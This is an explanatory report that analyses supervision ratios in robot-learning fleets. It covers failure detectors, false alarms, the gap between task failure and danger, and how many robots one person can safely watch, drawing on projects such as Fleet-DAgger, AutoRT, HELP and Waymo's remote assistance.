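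Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore designed their training method to treat corrections as hints about what the robot should try, not as movements to copy exactly. When one person supervises several robot arms, a poor correction that sets the task back also takes longer to finish, while the other arms go unwatched.

Skill at keeping robots productive may not help a supervisor prevent harm. An arm whose cup has caught on the edge of a box is stalled but usually harmless, while an arm about to hit somebody's hand may, as with the neglect curve, show no loss of progress. A supervisor who has stepped in at hundreds of stalls has had plenty of practice at spotting a stalled arm, but very little at spotting one that is about to hit something.

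Little of this evidence comes from people standing beside several robot arms that are learning. The eight people in *Q-OIL* each supervised one arm on a screen. The studies with many robots used vehicles, nearly all of them simulated, and the OFFSET commanders worked indoors, where they could not see their vehicles. A supervisor in the same room can hear a motor strain and see an arm move at the edge of their vision, which should help. But they have to walk between tables, turn their back on some arms to reset others and keep their hands out of the way. A direct test would put people beside two, four and eight real arms for several hours, stage a few harmless hazards, such as a foam hand on the table, and count how often they stopped the arm in time.

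## Robots that ask for help

A supervisor who has to notice every problem unaided must keep watching every robot. With alerts, software on each robot estimates whether the rollout is going wrong and calls a person if so, which lets the person help other robots between calls.

If someone had to watch the 10-minute robot constantly to know when it needs help, the ratio would be 1:1. Its fan-out of 11 is possible only if something, such as an alert or the robot obviously stopping, brings the person back at the right moment.

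### Sharing people among a fleet

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how to divide a few people's attention among a fleet of robots while the robots learn. The name comes from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, a training method that repeatedly adds an expert's corrections to a set of examples and retrains the policy on the whole set.

The model has N robots and M people, with far more robots than people. All the robots run the same policy, and each person helps one robot at a time by teleoperating or resetting it. At every time step, the software gives each robot a priority score and sends any free person to the unassisted robot with the highest score. Each person stays with a robot for a minimum time, so that they don't keep switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if somebody is idle.

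The version that Hoque and colleagues recommend ranks robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck, for example because they have fallen over.
2. Robots whose policy is uncertain. The software trains several networks on different samples of the data and measures how much their proposed actions disagree.
3. Robots at risk of getting stuck, as estimated by a separate network trained on past examples.

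At first, the software leaves stuck robots where they are, because resetting a robot with a bad policy mostly lets it fail again. People instead spend their time demonstrating the task to the other robots.

To compare such schemes, Hoque and colleagues defined the return on human effort, which is the fleet's performance divided by the human effort spent on it:

Return on human effort = (M ÷ N) × total reward ÷ (1 + total help time)

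In their experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and help time is counted in hundreds of time steps. The denominator is 1 plus the help time, which avoids dividing by zero when nobody helps. If 10 people supervise 100 robots that complete 1,000 tasks with 5,000 steps of help, the return is 0.1 × 1,000 ÷ 51, or 1.96. With half the help and the same number of tasks, the return would be 3.85.

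The formula divides performance per robot by help time per person, and it counts time spent on standby or watching as zero. If 20 people instead of ten shared the same 5,000 steps of help, the return would therefore double to 3.92, although the fleet would have done no more work and the extra ten people would mostly have stood idle. The formula is a reasonable way to compare two methods with the same people and robots, but a poor way to choose a supervision ratio. Harm lowers the score only if it prevents a task from being completed or takes time to fix.

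### What the Fleet-DAgger tests found

Hoque and colleagues simulated 100 robots on three tasks: a humanoid walking, a four-legged robot walking, and a robot hand turning a cube. The ten supervisors were programs that had already mastered the tasks. The recommended scheme had the highest return on human effort on all three tasks, up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives.

Part of the benefit came from having corrections at all, and choosing the right robot to correct sometimes mattered much less. The researchers ran the trained policies for another 10,000 steps without further teaching. Humanoids trained with the recommended scheme completed 771 walks, those trained with randomly assigned help completed 746, and those trained only on recorded demonstrations completed none. On the cube task, random help produced the better policy, with 7,360 successes against 6,033 for the recommended scheme,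 although its robots also needed more resets.

In the physical test, two members of the research team supervised four robot arms that pushed small cubes to target positions. They steered arms over the internet by choosing one of four pushes on a keyboard, and moved a cube back by hand when it reached the edge of its board. The recommended scheme again did best on every measure, but only by a small margin. One reason, the researchers suggest, is that several pushes may be equally good, so a policy can be uncertain between them without needing help.

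They also varied the number of simulated supervisors from 1 to 50. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the robots got stuck faster than the supervisor could reset them, so resets took up almost all of the supervisor's time. This is the same saturation as in the one-person queue. On the two walking tasks, ten supervisors gave the highest return, and 50 achieved hardly more than 25. But the simulation assumes that supervisors always know what each robot is doing and can switch between robots instantly, the two things people find hardest. The best ratio for real people is probably fewer than the ten robots per person that worked best in simulation.

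### Supervisors who do the task differently

Real supervisors also do the same task in different ways. If one person pushes a block clockwise around an obstacle and another pushes it anticlockwise, a policy that outputs a single action tends to learn the average of the two, which doesn't get the block around the obstacle. The alerts also become less reliable, since two networks may disagree simply because they learned from different people.

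Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, addressed both problems by training networks that give every possible action a score, so that clockwise and anticlockwise can both score well. To measure uncertainty, they compare the full set of preferences in two such networks, using a quantity called the Jeffreys divergence. For a choice between a few actions, it is the sum of this term over all of them:

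(p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to the same action. If both networks give each direction 50%, the divergence is 0, even if one happens to pick clockwise and the other anticlockwise. If one gives clockwise 90% and the other 10%, the divergence is about 3.5, and the robot gets a high priority.

In a physical test with four arms and two people who favoured opposite directions, this method completed 36 pushes on average, against 7 for the earlier approach. Its return on human effort was 0.71 against 0.13, about five and a half times as high. Corrections made the robots more productive but did not reduce collisions. The blocks hit the obstacle or the edge 37 times on average, against 35 for the same kind of network trained without corrections, which completed only 20 pushes. Datta and colleagues suspect that the trials were too short for the robots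 to learn to avoid collisions.

### Alerts from real arms

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector that needs no examples of failure. During a rollout, the policy's network turns each camera image into a list of numbers. A method called optimal transport then matches the moments of the rollout with those of a successful human demonstration, keeping the total difference as small as possible. The detector repeats this for every demonstration and uses the smallest total as the failure score. If the score passes a threshold based on earlier successful rollouts, the software sends an alert.

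Alerts join a queue, and the next idle operator gets the earliest one. If necessary, the arm first moves back to a point where its score was at most a fifth of its current value. If a robot has tipped over a cup of marbles, for example, the operator can put the marbles back and then continue from a sensible position.

The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% across four tasks, with failures and successes weighted equally, but it varied considerably between tasks. On the marble-pouring task, the detector missed 2% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successful rollouts. On the task of hanging a mug on a holder, it missed 22% of failures and raised false alarms in 18% of successful rollouts.

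Over three rounds of testing, with training in between, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points with Yu and colleagues' system and by 8.8 points with Sirius, an earlier system whose operator watches the robot full time. Yu and colleagues' system started with more intervention because of the rewinding, so there was more to reduce.

Most of these results don't test supervision of several robots. Yu and colleagues ran three robots at once in only one experiment, on towel folding, where they collected more than twice as much correction data as with one robot in the same time. They treat a busier operator as a sign of efficiency. That is fair for data collection, but a busier operator has less time to notice what the detector misses.

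### Trying a software recovery before calling a person

Newer systems try to fix some failures themselves, which reduces the number of calls to the operator. *Recova* has one operator for four stations, each with two arms. Every 10 seconds, a vision model compares the scene with how it looked at the start. If the robot has disturbed the scene, for example by leaving a ring stuck at an angle on a peg, a second policy trained for recoveries gets up to 50 seconds to fix it. The software calls the operator if the recovery fails, no suitable recovery is available, or the robot has stalled without disturbing anything.

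In one 14-minute session, people controlled the robots for 11% of the four stations' combined time. With a single operator, that means steering one station for about 6 minutes, or about 44% of the session, while the other three carried on. Over four rounds of training on one task, drawing a mahjong tile, human takeovers fell from seven of eight episodes to none of seven. Seven episodes are too few to show that the robot no longer needs help, because a robot that still needed a takeover in 35% of episodes would complete seven in a row without one about 5% of the time.

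The monitor in *Recova* is also slow compared with many physical hazards. It takes a median of 4.5 seconds to answer, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. To warn before the gripper bursts a bottle, 8 seconds after the first visible sign, a check would have to begin within 3.5 seconds of that sign. With checks every 10 seconds, that would happen about 35% of the time, even if the model always recognised the problem.

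Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a scheduler that repeatedly chooses what controls the robot's arm. It can leave control with the learning policy, steer the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, or run a programmed sequence such as reopening the gripper and grasping again. It occasionally makes the learning policy work alone to test how good it has become.

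Across five tasks, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator makes the corrections. Software and people together controlled about 56% of the steps, so the arm still needed plenty of help, but software provided nearly all of it. As the learning policy improved on a ring-moving task, its share of control rose from 36% to 91%.

Lin and colleagues ran a single arm, and a person remained as a safety override, mostly needed early in training when the policy could enter unsafe states. Someone who must be ready to override the robot has to watch it. The 0.77% doesn't include watching, so dividing 1 by 0.0077 doesn't establish that one person could supervise 130 such arms.

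| Project | Most real robots at once | Simulated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Hoque and colleagues | 4 arms, 2 people | 100 robots, 10 programs as supervisors |
| Datta and colleagues | 4 arms, 2 people | 100 robots, 10 programs as supervisors |
| Yu and colleagues | 3 robots, in one experiment | None |
| *Recova* | 4 stations, 1 person | None with human supervision |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 arm | None |

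None of these projects tested its alerts with more than four real robots per person. Zhai and colleagues went further, using software that predicts when a person needs to take over a robot, but they also kept a floor operator watching all twelve robots.

### False alarms

A detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real failure. *SAFECAST* (2026) explains that a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but leaves more failures undetected.

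Developers often set the threshold with a statistical method that limits false alarms to a chosen rate, such as 5%. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that this guarantee applies only to successful rollouts under familiar conditions. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, and it may stop holding after a policy update or a change in the room, both of which are routine in robot learning.

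Each false alarm takes a person's attention and may spoil a good rollout. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this in simulation, where they could return to any moment of a rollout and try different responses from there. They asked when it pays to stop a robot and reset it at an alarm, compared with never intervening:

Highest affordable false-alarm rate = failures per success × cost saved per failure ÷ cost of one false alarm

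In one of the two main test conditions, the policy failed in 13.7% of rollouts, or about 0.16 failures per success. Stopping a failed rollout at its very first moment would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets. A false alarm wastes about 1.24, because the robot needs a reset and then has to repeat the task. Stopping rollouts early therefore saves more than it wastes only if false alarms interrupt fewer than about 3% of successful rollouts. Across the two conditions, this limit was between 2.0% and 3.3%, even for a perfect detector that caught every failure immediately. A real monitor tuned for 5% false alarms produced about 7% on new rollouts, and another produced 26.5%.

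These figures assume that a reset counts as much as ten typical successful attempts, which suits a project with many robots and few people. If resets are quick and robot time is scarce, a project can accept many more false alarms, although one simple monitor still wasn't worth using when a reset counted as only two attempts.

When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues responded to alarms with a short programmed recovery instead of a reset, the overhead of acting on them fell by a factor of 3 to 13, which supports trying software recovery first. *Body and Soul* (2026) likewise identifies recovery, rather than detection, as the bottleneck after an alert.

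### Missed failures at 1:3 and 1:12

If the detector misses a failure, the robot goes unwatched because the person relies on alerts. Suppose each arm makes 15 attempts an hour and fails at one in five, as in the invented hour, but the robots now reset and label their own rollouts. The detector misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of successes, rates between those for the two tasks that Yu and colleagues reported in detail. A correct alert takes the person a minute and a false one takes half a minute. The person spends the remaining time watching one arm at a time.

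| Per hour | 1:3 | 1:12 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 36 |
| Correct alerts | 8.1 | 32.4 |
| False alarms | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Missed failures | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Time spent on alerts | 10 min | 40 min |
| Chance of watching a given arm | 28% | 3% |
| Missed failures that nobody sees | 0.65 | 3.5 |

Four times as many arms produce more than five times as many unseen failures. Most will be harmless, such as a cup in the wrong box. If one in a hundred breaks something or hurts someone, that happens about once every 154 working hours at 1:3 (once a month) and once every 29 at 1:12 (more than once a week).

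The extra arms also make four times as many attempts, so the rate of unseen failures per attempt rises only from 1.4% to 1.9%. The person adds little as a backup even with three arms, and almost nothing with twelve. A better detector would help more. If the detector missed only 2% of failures, as on the marble task, twelve arms would have 0.72 missed failures an hour even if nobody looked up, close to the figure for three arms with the weaker detector.

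The example also assumes that people spend their free time watching, but they have less reason to watch as detectors become more reliable. A supervisor who relies only on the alerts will catch none of the detector's misses, so the 0.65 at 1:3 would go back up to 0.9.

### Detecting failure is different from detecting danger

All these calculations concern failed tasks, but a robot can also do harm while completing its task. This is the main objection to relying on alerts for safety, and it applied to fan-out too. Yu and colleagues count a rollout as a failure if the robot doesn't finish in time. The central challenge in *RAFAIL* (2026) is to determine whether an unusual movement affects task success, so its detector is meant to ignore movements that don't. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) calls its measure a safety score, but the score estimates whether the robot will complete the task. An arm that brushed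 past someone's face while putting the cup in the right box would count as a success under all three.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStage*, tested how often robots complete tasks unsafely, using 97 simulated tasks and four robot policies. In one task, a bottle stands on top of a coffee can, and the instruction is to move the can onto a plate. A robot that simply picks up the can knocks the bottle over but still counts as successful. About 71% of successful rollouts broke a safety condition. Reminding the policy to be safe barely changed this, and describing the specific hazard mostly made it complete fewer tasks.

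Luo and colleagues designed every task so that the most direct approach was unsafe, so we can infer little about ordinary work from the 71% figure. *SafeManip* (2026) used two existing sets of simulated tasks. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of rollouts broke at least one safety rule in one set, and 3% to 27% did in the other. In both sets, some successful rollouts also broke safety rules.

Failure and danger often occur together. In *SafeManip*, failed rollouts were 1.7 to 7 times as likely as successful ones to break a rule each time a safety-relevant situation came up. Luo and colleagues found that nearly 70% of their rollouts were unsafe, and that about a third of those unsafe rollouts succeeded at the task. A perfect failure detector would have raised an alarm in the other two thirds.

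But a robot may ask for help only after it has done harm. According to *MANIGUARD* (2026), weak policies tend to first break a safety rule as soon as they touch an object, and stronger ones in the middle of the task. A detector that waits for progress to stall would usually not raise an alarm at either point.

Some detectors respond to the robot's movement. One of the two signals in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) reliably catches many failures in which the robot behaves dangerously, but it depends on erratic behaviour, so it could miss an arm that moves smoothly towards a person's hand.

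Developers could also train a detector directly on examples of danger, much as Hoque and colleagues trained their risk score on examples of robots getting stuck. Their training data for the cube task included 47 dropped cubes in about 20,000 recorded steps. Developers can't collect injuries such as crushed hands in the same way, so those examples would have to come from simulation or from staged events with dummies.

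Written rules avoid the need for examples. *MANIGUARD* checks rules at every step of a rollout, for example that a jar must stay on the table until its lid is closed. This works well in simulation, where the software knows the exact position of every object. On a real robot, cameras would have to estimate whether the lid is closed, and the rules would cover only the hazards somebody had thought of.

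Hoque and colleagues rank robots at risk of getting stuck below those already stuck, and Yu and colleagues serve the earliest alert first. Even with a good danger detector, neither system would necessarily send a person to a dangerously moving robot before one with a stalled arm. A danger alert should therefore stop the robot before calling for a person.

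## Ratios reported by robot-learning projects

Tests of alerts such as those in Fleet-DAgger and ARMADA used only a few real arms. Projects with larger fleets rely mostly on people to notice trouble. Several of these projects report ratios, which range from three to eight robots per person, but two large ones give none. A ratio rarely gets more than a sentence or two, so interpreting it requires details given elsewhere, such as how far the robots could move and what else the person was doing.

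### Mobile robots in four office buildings

In *AutoRT*, each robot drove to a spot with objects nearby, where a model described the camera image in words. The language model used this description to propose and screen tasks, and also chose what should control the arm for each one. After attempting a task, the robot moved on.

A scripted routine handled simple picking. RT-2, a Google model that turns images and instructions directly into movements, could try a slightly wider range of tasks. A teleoperator did the harder tasks.

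| Control | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attempts (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted picking | 73,293 | 21% | 15,400 |
| Teleoperation | 3,060 | 82% | 2,500 |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% | 44 |

*Attempts over seven months. The last column multiplies the two before it.*

Ahn and colleagues cut back on RT-2 because it often failed in rooms unlike those in its training data. Teleoperation made up 4% of the attempts but about 14% of the successes. It also produced the most varied movements, which the researchers wanted most.

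At three to five mobile robots per person, the peak of just over 20 robots would have needed five to seven people. Some robots stayed in one place, and one person watched up to eight of those. Ahn and colleagues say stationary robots were easier to supervise because they had a smaller range of motion. That is a better reason for a high ratio than the usual one, that the robots need little help, because a robot that can't drive can't hit anyone who stays out of the arm's reach.

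Before each attempt, software randomly chose how the robot would be controlled, with odds that depended mainly on the number of robots per person. With three robots per person, it chose teleoperation less than a third of the time. If the share had been exactly a third and all attempts had taken equally long, two or three robots would have needed the same person at once 26% of the time. Over the whole project, only 4% of attempts were teleoperated, so such overlaps were probably rare.

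Supervisors still had to choose between driving one robot and looking after the rest. Ahn and colleagues wanted each person to collect at least as much teleoperated data as someone with a single robot, and accepted that the autonomous robots might get less help. They report a small gain over that baseline, because a robot could drive to a fresh scene instead of waiting for someone to tidy up the old one. This also helps explain how one person could manage three to five robots, since these supervisors only occasionally had to do the resets that took up most of the work in the invented hour.

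### The line-of-sight rule

While a supervisor steers one robot through an awkward task, two to four others may be driving around or reaching for things. Besides the force limit and the emergency-stop buttons, Ahn and colleagues required each robot to stay inside a set area. Unless a barrier enclosed the workspace, at least one person also had to keep every robot in line of sight.

The other projects compared here don't describe such a rule in their main texts, although a floor operator who walks among the robots, as in *HELP*, will usually satisfy it.

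In effect, the rule makes the ratio depend on the building's layout. One person might be able to see two robots in a corridor with side offices and twenty in an open cafeteria. The rule sets no maximum number or distance. It also requires only that the supervisor be able to see the robots, so someone watching only the one they are steering still complies. Distance matters most if the stop button is on the robot, because a supervisor ten metres away would need about seven seconds to walk to it, nearly as long as the gripper takes to burst the bottle.

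The rule doesn't require anyone to watch a robot behind a barrier. The barrier protects passers-by, but only the force limit guards against damage inside it. Still, the rule is easy to follow and check, and it prevents a mobile robot from working unfenced in a room where nobody can see it.

### Unsuitable tasks that got past the filter

Ahn and colleagues tested how well the language model screened its own proposals. Across 64 scenes it proposed 259 tasks, and the researchers judged 31 of them unsuitable, meaning unsafe or beyond the robot's abilities. The filter rejected 17 of the 31 and let 14 through, and it also rejected 28 suitable tasks. Ahn and colleagues consider needless rejection the better kind of mistake because it reduces variety only a little.

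All 14 unsuitable tasks that the filter missed were for teleoperation. The instructions for teleoperation asked the language model to avoid boring tasks and propose "complex, creative, precise and dexterous motions", which made odd proposals more likely. The teleoperator rejected all 14, which shows the value of having a person check, but the teleoperator had to read each task anyway in order to do it. People did not necessarily read the tasks that went to the scripted routine or RT-2, which together made 96% of the project's attempts. In the sample, the filter missed no unsuitable tasks of this kind, probably because the instructions limited these tasks to simple actions such as "pick sponge".

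In a harsher test, the team set up five scenes containing things a robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. Without the safety rules in either step, only 15% of the tasks that passed the filter were acceptable. With the rules in both steps, 83% were, which still left about one in six unacceptable, although ordinary offices contain fewer such objects or people.

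Screening a task's description also can't prevent a bad movement. "Pick up the sponge" passes every rule, but an arm doing it can still knock a cup of coffee into a keyboard, and only the force limit or a person watching could stop that.

The ratio does not count some of the people who kept the robots working. Ahn and colleagues thank 16 people for help with data collection, evaluation and supervision, and another seven for setting up and maintaining the robots. The team also gathered more than 100 toys, cans and other objects and put a different selection around the rooms each day. In a small trial, the robots announced a score after each attempt for how much the recording differed from earlier ones. The supervisor then rearranged the furniture and objects to raise the score, which improved the data but added another task to watching the robots.

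### Two people and twelve robots

In *HELP*, where a floor operator and a remote teleoperator share the twelve robots, a takeover goes like this:

1. The floor operator presses a key on the portable keyboard to select a robot, or a program that predicts takeovers flags it.
2. The robot discards the movements that its policy had queued and goes into standby.
3. The teleoperator gets a notification, and the system switches the headset to that robot's cameras.
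4. Once commands from the headset start to arrive, the teleoperator has control and carries out the recovery.

The key should therefore also work as a stop, since the robot abandons its plan before the teleoperator does anything. Unlike with a button on the robot, the floor operator doesn't have to walk over to use it. But a gripper that pauses while squeezing a bottle may keep squeezing until the teleoperator is free, and Zhai and colleagues don't report how long robots waited in standby. If the headset's signal drops out for too long during a recovery, the robot holds its pose until the person's commands resume, which is a poor choice when it is tilting a beaker, though harmless when its gripper is empty.

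A reset begins when a program marks the task as finished or someone requests one. The robot stops and locks itself, and the server saves the recording. The other robots keep moving while the floor operator rearranges the objects.

The team tested the system on four laboratory tasks. Each round of training combined recordings of the teleoperator's recoveries with useful segments that another program had extracted from the robots' own rollouts.

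| Task | Success rate, before → after | Completions per hour, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a beaker in a refrigerator | 20% → 80% | 10 → 42 |
| Load a microplate reader | 30% → 90% | 13 → 42 |
| Move four test tubes to another rack | 35% → 95% | 14 → 37 |
| Put a stir bar in a beaker and the beaker on a stirrer | 55% → 90% | 66 → 112 |

*Results of Zhai and colleagues after two rounds of training, or one for the stirrer.*

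The gains are large, though each success rate probably comes from about 20 attempts, since all the rates are multiples of 5%. The team compared its method with training on the recoveries alone, which in the final round gave 60% on the refrigerator and 70% on the test tubes. Both methods used the same two people and twelve robots, so the results don't show that twelve was a good number. Nobody repeated the experiment with six robots, or with one person per robot, to see how much the policy improved per hour of work.

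The work also took more human effort than the ratio suggests. Training used 1,627 recoveries by a teleoperator across the four tasks, more than the 1,123 segments that the software kept from the robots' own rollouts. If each recovery took a minute, which is a guess, they would have taken 27 hours in total. To train the cutting software, annotators who are not included in the count of two marked points in videos of robots and scored how far the task had progressed. The full collection contains more than 460,000 such points.

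In the tests, dropping a test tube or spilling liquid counted as a failure, which is stricter than counting only whether the robot eventually finished. Zhai and colleagues don't say how often drops and spills happened during data collection, when the policies were worse. The refrigerator policy initially failed in 80% of tests, and presumably some of those failures were dropped beakers.

### What the floor operator can see

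Zhai and colleagues don't describe how the twelve robots are laid out. If they stood in two rows of six with an aisle between them, a floor operator putting test tubes back at the third table on the left would have some view of only two of the other eleven robots, the ones on either side, at the edge of their vision. The six across the aisle would be behind the operator, and the other three in the same row would be too far along to see without turning.

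If a gripper behind the operator starts squeezing a bottle at a random moment during a 30-second reset, the operator has 8 seconds to stop it. Allowing 2 seconds to recognise the problem and press the right key leaves 6 seconds to look round. An operator who looks up only after the reset will be in time in one case out of five, provided they look at the right robot first.

Looking up more often helps only to a limited extent. Checking each of the nine robots out of view for half a second takes 4.5 seconds, so doing this every ten seconds would take nearly half of the operator's time and make the resets much slower.

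Even an operator with no resets to do would miss things. If they looked at each of the twelve robots for one second, they would return to each one every 12 seconds. With 6 seconds to spare, they would catch the bottle about half the time. Real operators would probably do better, because odd movements and noises draw attention and experienced people know which robots to worry about. Zhai and colleagues stress that the floor operator learns when the policy is likely to fail. This helps with familiar failures, which are usually the less dangerous ones.

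The takeover predictor could catch some problems outside the operator's view, but it learned from that operator's key presses. When the floor operator pressed the key, the system saved the robot's camera images as an example of a robot that needed help. Examples of robots that didn't need help came from ordinary rollouts. If a robot was about to drop a beaker behind the operator's back and nobody pressed the key, that moment could end up among the examples of normal operation. Zhai and colleagues don't report the predictor's accuracy or either person's response times, so it's impossible to say how many of the moments the operator missed would be caught by the predictor.

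The number of robots moving at once may also have been much lower than twelve. Three of the tasks took the robots 67 to 105 seconds on average. With a typical rollout of 90 seconds and a 30-second reset, the fan-out formula gives four robots for one person doing the resets, and no more than three would be moving on average. If each reset took only 10 seconds, up to nine could be moving. Takeovers lengthen rollouts, which would raise both figures somewhat. Reporting how many robots were typically moving at once would make the ratio much more informative.

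### Cheap arms and pushed blocks

Two projects with less dangerous robots report similar ratios. *ArmnetBench v0.1* had one operator for three cells, two with one arm each and one with two arms. The parts for a cell cost between $359 and $477, so a broken arm was a small loss.

At ten seconds per rollout, the 2,520 rollouts would have required seven hours of active work from an operator. This excludes the time operators spent monitoring every active cell throughout each rollout. Monitoring was necessary because rollouts had no fixed time limit and the operator had to judge when to end each attempt.

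Some faults still weren't corrected at the time. The team later removed two rollouts because someone had reset the scene incorrectly. The front camera on one cell was out of alignment while six of the seven policies ran there, although it isn't clear whether nobody noticed or someone decided to leave it. These faults couldn't hurt anyone, but they stayed visible for much longer than eight seconds.

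*ArmnetBench* evaluates trained policies, so the operator doesn't correct the robots and the policies don't change between rollouts. The project plans to automate resets and scoring so that one operator can supervise more cells. This would remove most of the ten seconds of work but add cells to monitor.

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, have already automated much of this. Their robots at Google DeepMind pushed blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". The model controlling a robot also learned to predict how many steps remained until the goal. When that number fell close to zero, the software counted the attempt as a success and ended it. The same prediction supplied the training reward by crediting movements that brought the goal nearer, so nobody had to label anything.

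One operator monitored three or four of these stations in runs of about 20 hours. The operator only had to reset a station if a block fell off the table or nobody had shuffled the blocks for five minutes, but could also end an attempt by hand if a station got into a bad state. The robots' success rate rose from about 62% to about 87%, with only about 3% more recordings than the team already had for that kind of task.

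This is close to an ideal case for a high ratio of robots to people. Each new instruction can start from wherever the last one left the blocks, so most attempts need no reset, and a block that falls off can wait. Both conditions that call for the operator concern the flow of data, so neither would summon the operator if someone leaned over the table at the wrong moment. A 20-hour run is too long for one person, so "a single human operator" must mean one at a time, working in shifts.

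Ghasemipour and colleagues contrast their ratio with the one person per robot that teleoperated demonstrations require. But their method starts from a policy trained on such demonstrations, so an estimate of the total labour for a new task has to include that earlier one-to-one work. It's fair to leave it out when estimating the labour needed for each extra hour of practice.

### Fleets with no stated number of supervisors

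In *Learning while Deploying*, four of the 16 two-armed robots restocked groceries. The other 12 worked on longer jobs: three made tea, three made fruit juice, three made cocktails and three packed shoes. A human operator intervened when they judged that a rollout needed correction. Wang and colleagues don't say how many operators there were.

Their records allow a rough estimate. One 8-hour run produced 1,604 rollouts, or about 200 an hour. If a person reset each scene in 30 seconds, the resets alone would keep nearly two people busy without a break. Resetting a tea set probably takes longer. With corrections and watching included, four or five people seems a reasonable guess, for a ratio of about 1:3 or 1:4. Fewer people could be enough if the robots did some of their own resets.

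The robots sliced fruit and brewed tea with hot water, which is riskier than pushing blocks. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their learning method doesn't explicitly model safety. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, so a robot that splashes hot water towards someone's hand but still fills the cups earns the full reward. Training will then tend to reinforce that behavior.

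The central computer published a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, and half of the versions reached a robot within 38 seconds. Robots loaded the latest version between rollouts, so a supervisor might see a slightly different policy each time.

Before the fleet started, people controlled the robots for about 525 hours, far more than the roughly 60 robot-hours in a typical online session. They spent 337 of those hours giving demonstrations and 188 deliberately steering the robots into failures and unusual situations.

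*SOP* (2026) describes the system that Wang and colleagues built on. Ten robots of the same model restocked groceries, folded laundry and assembled boxes. After three hours of training, success rates reached 94% to 98%. People corrected robots that were about to fail, and two of the tasks ran continuously for over 36 hours. The main text doesn't say how many people made corrections or who was there overnight. Its figures for completions per hour exclude the time that people spent on resets.

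This matters for the project's main claim about fleets, which is that training speeds up almost in proportion to the number of robots. One robot took 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two took 126.5 and four took 71.7. Four robots were therefore 2.4 times as fast as one, well short of four times. The labour saved depends entirely on the staffing:

| People supervising four robots | Working time to reach 80% | Compared with one person and one robot |
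|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 minutes | 59% less |
| 2 | 143 minutes | 17% less |
| 4 | 287 minutes | 65% more |

*Calculated from the training times in *SOP*, with invented staffing.*

The published figures don't show whether one person supervised all four robots or each robot had its own supervisor. A single supervisor would save a great deal of work, while one per robot would let the fleet finish sooner but need more labour in total. Either choice is reasonable, depending on whether a project is short of time or people.

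### Where the ratios come from

None of these ratios comes from a safety test. Ahn and colleagues adjusted how the robots were controlled to suit the number of people available, and gave one person more robots when the robots stayed still. Zhai and colleagues call two people for twelve robots their typical configuration. The three cells per operator in *ArmnetBench* were all the cells in use. Ghasemipour and colleagues likewise say that one operator monitored their full fleet, so their ratio reflects how many stations they had, not the most one person could manage.

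To test whether a ratio is safe, a project would have to vary it and record how often people stopped a harmful movement in time. None of the projects reports doing this. Their main texts also give no count of injuries, near misses or late stops, so readers can't tell whether a project whose ratio seemed to work was just lucky.

In the table, "left out" means people whose work the project needed but didn't count in its ratio. For the two projects without a ratio, that includes the supervisors.

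| Project | People : robots | Fenced or open | What the people did | Who or what noticed failures | Left out of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, mobile robots | 1:3 to 1:5 | Open offices, kitchens and cafeterias, with set areas for driving | Watched, teleoperated, occasionally reset | Supervisor, force sensors | Setup and maintenance staff |
| Ahn and colleagues, stationary robots | Up to 1:8 | Not stated | Watched | Supervisor, force sensors | Setup and maintenance staff |
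| Zhai and colleagues | 2:12 | Not stated | One watched and reset, one teleoperated | Floor operator, takeover predictor | Demonstrators, video annotators |
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | 1:3 | Low cardboard walls | Watched, ended rollouts, reset, scored | Operator | Demonstrators |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | 1:3 or 1:4 | Not stated in the main text | Watched, reset when blocks fell or went unshuffled | Model for success, operator for fallen blocks | Demonstrators, relief operators |
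| Wang and colleagues | Not stated, 16 robots | Not stated | Corrected | Human operators | Supervisors, people behind 525 hours of earlier data |
| *SOP* | Not stated in the main text, 10 robots | Not stated in the main text | Corrected, reset | Human supervisors | Supervisors, demonstrators |

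## Ratios and legal limits for driverless cars, delivery robots and drones

Companies already run thousands of driverless taxis on public roads with far fewer people per machine than any robot-learning project. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. These staff are not responsible for preventing accidents, so the ratio doesn't show that one person could easily supervise twelve robot arms.

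### Advising, driving and watching

Remote staff can do three things for a vehicle. They can advise it by answering a question while the vehicle keeps control. They can drive it with a wheel or other controls. Or they can watch it continuously and step in when they notice a problem.

Waymo's staff advise its cars. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and the next free person replies, for example by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car decides whether to follow the suggestion. It keeps driving while it waits, and it has usually resolved the question before anyone answers. Waymo doesn't expect its staff to spot trouble and didn't design the requests for avoiding collisions.

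In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

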